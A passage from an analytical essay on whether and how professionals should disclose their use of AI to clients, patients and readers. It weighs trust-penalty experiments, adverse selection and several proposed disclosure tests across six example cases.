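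Such heavy penalties are dangerous when detection is unreliable. Akpinar and colleagues mention a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota who was expelled after faculty reviewers judged that his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. A writer who never uses AI could face the same accusation and would have nothing to disclose.

Some of Hwang's freelancers reasoned much like the one in this example. One said it was better to ask for forgiveness "because the pros of using it (AI) just outweigh the cons so much". But most of the freelancers believed that clients could already spot AI, so they can't all have been counting on secrecy. They may also have overestimated the risk of telling clients. While 78% of clients said they would permit AI, 66% of workers thought they were allowed to use it, though this gap could be due to chance.

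Hwang and colleagues showed workers real clients' AI policies and found them more willing to disclose their AI use under policies that encouraged it. Under a ban, many would have kept quiet because disclosure would prove that they had broken the rule. Yet clients with bans expected to be told about violations. A ban may therefore leave the clients who care most about AI use less informed about it than other clients.

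### What silence does to everyone else

The writer's choice also affects other people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) applies economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. In the standard example, buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, so they offer an average price. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling and the average quality falls, which economists call adverse selection.

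In research, the buyers are hiring committees and grant panels, which read a candidate's papers partly to predict their future work. If they cannot tell which papers relied heavily on AI, they may choose people who are good at using AI over people who are good at research. A candidate who discloses bears the whole trust penalty, while the benefit of better information is spread across the research system. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure cannot solve the problem, and that disclosure needs to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable.

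One reply they consider is that science exists to produce knowledge, so a good result is good however someone obtained it. This is persuasive for a reader who wants to use the result, especially if they can check it independently, but less so for a committee choosing a candidate. The committee might decide that it wants skill with AI, but it needs to know which skill the candidate's papers demonstrate.

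An opposing argument, which economists call unravelling, is that silence should eventually stop being an advantage. Suppose clients know that some writers use no AI, some use it for proofreading and some have it write everything. Writers who use none have a reason to say so, because clients would otherwise group them with the rest. Once they do, clients assume heavier AI use among the writers who stay silent. The proofreaders then have a reason to disclose too, which leaves only the heaviest users silent. Clients could then infer heavy use from silence, so nobody would gain by hiding it.

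The ratings of research abstracts fit the start of this process. Readers trusted an abstract much more when they knew that people had written it, with or without AI editing, than when they didn't know who had written it. Knowing that AI had written it barely raised their trust. Authors who used little or no AI would therefore have the most to gain from a believable label.

But unravelling requires clients to believe what writers tell them, and a writer can hardly prove that they didn't use AI. If anyone can claim "no AI" without risk, heavy users will do so too, and clients will learn little from the claim. Clients must also notice when a writer hasn't said whether they used AI, and the Duke experiment suggests that people tend to assume unlabelled text is human work. Where people do suspect AI, they may suspect everyone, as Akpinar's readers almost did when guessing. Silence would then protect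 AI users less, but it would also hurt people who hadn't used AI.

Adverse selection therefore seems to better describe work that clients cannot check and do not think to ask about. Unravelling is more plausible where a platform or publisher asks everyone the same question and can verify some of the answers, for example by inspecting drafts or saved conversations. Asking everyone also means that people who used AI cannot pass as non-users just by staying silent, although some will still lie.

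### Whether the penalty is a reason not to disclose

Disclosure made customers in these experiments trust good work less, which gives businesses a reason to say nothing. But a strong reaction to a fact is also some evidence that the fact matters to customers. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician didn't warn her of a risk because she expected patients to act on the warning, and that reason later helped Montgomery's case. A designer who hides the use of AI because clients would leave is in a similar position.

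A fall in trust is weaker evidence than a changed decision. Prajod's readers became less willing to subscribe after seeing detailed notices, though their decision was hypothetical. Akpinar's readers chose which version of each abstract they preferred. Those who were guessing about AI use had no clear preference, but informed readers chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time. Knowing that AI was used can therefore change decisions in its favour as well as against it.

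The penalty might instead come from readers misunderstanding the label. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi thought readers took the label to mean that AI had produced the whole article without supervision. If an editor had supervised it, the label misled readers, and the remedy would be a clearer label.

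However, clearer labels have not consistently helped. Trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, and Prajod's detailed notices did worse than the short ones, even though the detailed ones mentioned human review. Some people may not have believed these assurances, which would be reasonable given how many errors reviewers miss. Others may have understood the labels and still wanted a person to do the work.

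Lower trust can also be justified. Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, disclosing the use of AI would have given readers a good reason to trust the flagged articles less.

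To separate these explanations, researchers could tell some participants only that AI was used, and tell others what it did, who checked the result and how often such work contains errors. They could test each group's understanding before measuring trust. If the penalty disappeared among people who understood the facts, misunderstanding would have caused it, and better wording would help both sides. If it remained, the participants would be objecting to the use of AI itself. Some of their objections might be prejudice, but a client who pays for a designer's own judgment has a good reason to object.

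## Proposed tests for disclosure applied to the same cases

A professional willing to lose some trust by disclosing AI use still has to decide which uses to disclose. Scholars of medicine and research ethics have proposed tests for this, and California's bar drafted one for lawyers. Each test covers one field, so their conflicts become clear only when they are applied to the same cases.

### Tests for patients

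Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu published a test for hospitals in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. It is based on how likely an AI tool is to cause physical harm and whether patients could do anything useful if they knew about the tool. As Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* explains, a hospital should ask for consent if a tool scores high on both, notify patients if it scores high on one, and do neither if it scores low on both.

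According to Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the risk depends partly on how likely errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be, and patients can use the information if they can opt out or change their behaviour in a way that helps them. For example, someone who knows that AI drafted an email may be quicker to question an odd sentence, so the test requires notice of AI-drafted emails. The test covers only tools with human oversight, because autonomous AI is rare in healthcare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025).

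In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the paper on note-taking tools, suggests "proportionate transparency", under which the doctor's duty to explain AI grows with its influence on treatment decisions. The test ranks uses of AI but doesn't establish how much influence triggers the duty.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, by Koliou and colleagues, lists questions about a system's role and risk, including whether its output reaches the patient, whether it uses identifiable data, whether it changes a recommendation, and whether it would matter to a reasonable patient. The review does not weight the questions, but it gives examples. If AI only corrects the grammar of text a clinician has approved, a general statement by the hospital may be enough. The hospital should tell the individual patient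 about a chatbot, a personal risk estimate or a list of treatments ranked by AI. A predictive tool does not belong in the same category as a grammar checker just because a clinician reviews its output.

Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, propose a list of conditions, any one of which is generally enough reason to disclose the use of AI. Doctors should tell patients if AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or counselling, if it interacts with them directly, if their data will be used beyond ordinary care, or if the technology creates uncertainties that a reasonable patient would consider important.

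### Tests for researchers and lawyers

Price (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, describes a test by David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University. Under this test, researchers must disclose AI use only if it is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional if researchers use AI directly for a specific purpose, and substantial if, for example, AI makes decisions that affect the results, generates content or analyses data.

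*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar et al., 2026) would meet both conditions. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to code 20 interviews and suggest themes. They named the model, published their prompts and reported that Gemini agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, which was only fairly well. If they had used Gemini only to correct their spelling, the test would not have required disclosure. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) takes a similar position on help with writing. But researchers have not agreed on a threshold, and the International Science Council (2026), which is working on a global standard, still lists which uses to disclose as an open question.

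California's March 2026 draft, since replaced, would have required lawyers to tell clients about significant risks from technology and material effects on the work or its cost.

### Verdicts in six cases

Suppose that professionals use AI in these ways:

- Software corrects the grammar of a lawyer's letter to a client without changing its meaning.
- Software moves scans that look urgent to the top of a radiologist's list, and the radiologist reads every scan.
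- AI drafts a reply to a patient's question about a side effect, and a nurse reads it and sends it.
- An agent drafts a brief. A lawyer checks every citation and fact, and does enough research to notice anything missing.
- AI writes a news article, and a journalist edits it.
- A consultant's agent emails people outside the client's company and passes work to subagents.

Read literally, the six tests cover only 10 of the 36 combinations. The four medical tests cover the scan and the patient's message, and California's draft covers the letter and the brief. The sixth test covers only research papers, and none of the cases is one. We can fill in more of the table by treating the client, reader or outsider as the patient, and by counting financial or legal harm as well as physical harm. Verdicts in italics depend on stretching a test this way. "Yes" means the test requires disclosure.

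| Case | Mello, Char and Xu | Gerke | Koliou and colleagues | Santangelo and colleagues | Resnik and Hosseini | California, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar correction | *No* | *No* | *General notice only* | *No* | *No* | No |
| Scan triage | Only if delay is a serious risk | No answer | Yes | Only if it influences the diagnosis or adds important uncertainty | *Yes* | *Probably* |
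| Reply to a patient | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | *Yes* | *Probably* |
| Checked brief | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | Yes |
| News article | *Yes* | No answer | No answer | No answer | *Yes* | No answer |
| Consultant's agent: the client | No answer | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes, but unclear for subagents* | *Yes* |
| Consultant's agent: outsiders | No answer | No answer | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | No answer |

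The conclusion about grammar correction assumes that the letter stays private. If the software's maker could keep the letter and reuse its contents, the lawyer would have created a significant risk, and California's draft would have required disclosure even though the AI had only corrected punctuation.

### Why the tests disagree

The brief is the only case in which all six tests clearly require disclosure, even though it is the case where mistakes are least likely. Five of the tests have to be stretched to cover it, but the results still show that the duty to disclose has little to do with errors. Under a test based only on risk, the lawyer could stay silent, because checking has removed most of the risk. The JAMA test requires notice because the client can act on it by refusing the agent's help or asking for a lower fee. Resnik and Hosseini's test requires it because the agent generated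 the text, and checking does not change who wrote it. California's draft would have required it because the agent changed how the lawyer worked and probably what the work cost.

If the client had no choice about the agent and could do nothing else with the information, the JAMA test would no longer require notice of the brief. Resnik and Hosseini's test still would, because it doesn't depend on what the recipient can do.

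The tests differ more sharply on the scan. Suppose a radiologist has 60 scans to read, at ten minutes each, and the software wrongly puts a patient with bleeding in the brain last, so that patient waits almost ten hours. The radiologist will probably spot the bleeding, but only after the delay. A notice wouldn't help the patient much either, because the software ranks everyone on the list and nobody can easily opt out. Under the JAMA test, the hospital therefore has to notify patients only if it considers the risk of delay high. Under Resnik and Hosseini's test, the use counts as substantial however small the risk, because the software analysed an image.

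A hospital that applies the JAMA test has to estimate how many errors its staff will catch. *Consent All the Way Down* objects that the test relies on human oversight while conceding that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, can undermine it. The objection is strong because primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages. The article also cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. An organisation that cannot measure a risk may rate it low, since low scores on both inputs spare it any further work. Gerke and Simon point out that doctors with no duty to disclose a tool's risks also have less incentive to learn about them.

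*Consent All the Way Down* also argues that it is inconsistent to say hospital patients are too overwhelmed for more notices and then expect a patient's daughter to check an AI-written nursing note for errors. This argument is less convincing. Most relatives will not check the note, but a notice can still be worthwhile if a few do and one of them sees that a drug allergy is missing.

Mello, Char and Xu have a good reason to leave some uses of AI undisclosed. Patients may reject care that works better with AI, or think less of a helpful message once they know it came from AI. *Consent All the Way Down* accepts this reason for patient messages and mammograms, where there is evidence that patients react this way, but not for other tools. That seems right, because a hospital can test how patients react to a notice instead of assuming they will react badly.

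Four of the tests either give no answer for the news article or give one only for the benefit of someone other than its readers. Gerke's test applies only when AI influenced a decision, and an article might inform a vote, an investment or no decision at all. California's applies only when there is a client. The JAMA test requires notice, assuming readers can act on it, such as by checking the story elsewhere. The EU's exception for articles under editorial control means that notice is not required.

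The consultant's agent fits poorly with tests that assume a person checks the output first. The JAMA test excludes autonomous tools. An earlier framework by Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro, which the medical journalist Kusterbeck describes, covers them. Its criteria are how autonomous the tool is, whether it changes the care plan, how much clinical risk it adds and how burdensome the consent process would be. Rose and Shapiro would ask for informed consent before an AI tool makes decisions on its own.

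Resnik and Hosseini's test requires disclosure only when the use of AI is intentional, which is hard to apply to subagents. The consultant chose the agent, but may not know that it passed the market research to another company's AI. Under this test, the consultant could leave that research out of the disclosure, even though it was the least supervised part of the work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that disclosure matters especially for agents, because they can work independently and contribute a lot. The simplest fix is to treat everything an agent does towards a goal set by a person as intentional.

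### General notice, individual notice or consent

A duty to disclose can mean a general notice to everyone, such as a page on a hospital's website, or an individual notice about one piece of work.

The study by Stein and colleagues suggests that people want to be informed about AI more than they want an option to refuse it. The team surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US healthcare network and interviewed 20 of them. On a five-point agreement scale, the members averaged 4.48 for informing all patients about AI in their care and 3.33 for an option to refuse it. Nearly all the members were white and 17 had a degree, so other patients may feel differently.

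Stein and colleagues recommend general notice for low-risk systems, "assent" for those in between, and informed consent for high-risk ones. Assent is a simple yes or no without a full discussion of risks and alternatives. A system's risk depends on how reliable it is, how much clinicians are likely to defer to it and how sensitive its data is. An AI note-taker would need assent, because it records private conversations and can put mistakes in a patient's file.

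They make an exception when refusing a medium-risk system could harm the patient. Someone who refuses the note-taker loses nothing, because the doctor can write the notes. Someone with depression who refuses a chatbot proven to make psychotherapy more effective might recover more slowly. That patient needs a full discussion before deciding, even though the chatbot is no riskier than the note-taker.

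Together, the tests support at most a general notice for the scan. The hospital cannot offer each patient a separate list, and a notice during an emergency would come too late to be useful. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that Mello and colleagues want hospitals to be open about their AI use even where they need not tell patients at the point of care. But a hospital shouldn't present this notice as consent. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticises "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a long form or go without care at that clinic.

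The reply about a side effect needs an individual notice so that the patient knows which message to read more carefully. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that UC San Diego Health adds a notice to its AI-drafted messages, stating that part of the message was generated automatically and that a named doctor "reviewed and edited" it. A nurse who read a draft and sent it unchanged could not truthfully use that wording.

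Therapists may need to combine several measures. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends that they list important uses of AI publicly, describe each tool before switching it on and offer an alternative where feasible. Since November 2025, New Mexico has required counsellors and therapists who use AI to address informed consent and opting out.

For the brief, the lawyer needs to notify the client individually before the agent starts, while the client can still object or negotiate the fee. If the agent will send confidential material to a tool that might expose it, the lawyer also needs the client's consent. The tests give different results for the news article, so they cannot settle what form a notice should take. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* suggests a compromise for scientific journals that would also suit newspapers, in which writers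 tell editors about every use of AI and disclosure to readers is proportionate to the risk.

The consultant should get the client's consent before the agent contacts anyone. That consent should cover which outsiders the agent may contact, what it may tell them, and which companies' subagents may receive the client's data. The outsiders need an individual notice in the first email. They can't consent beforehand, because asking them would require contacting them, but they can stop replying or ask for a person.
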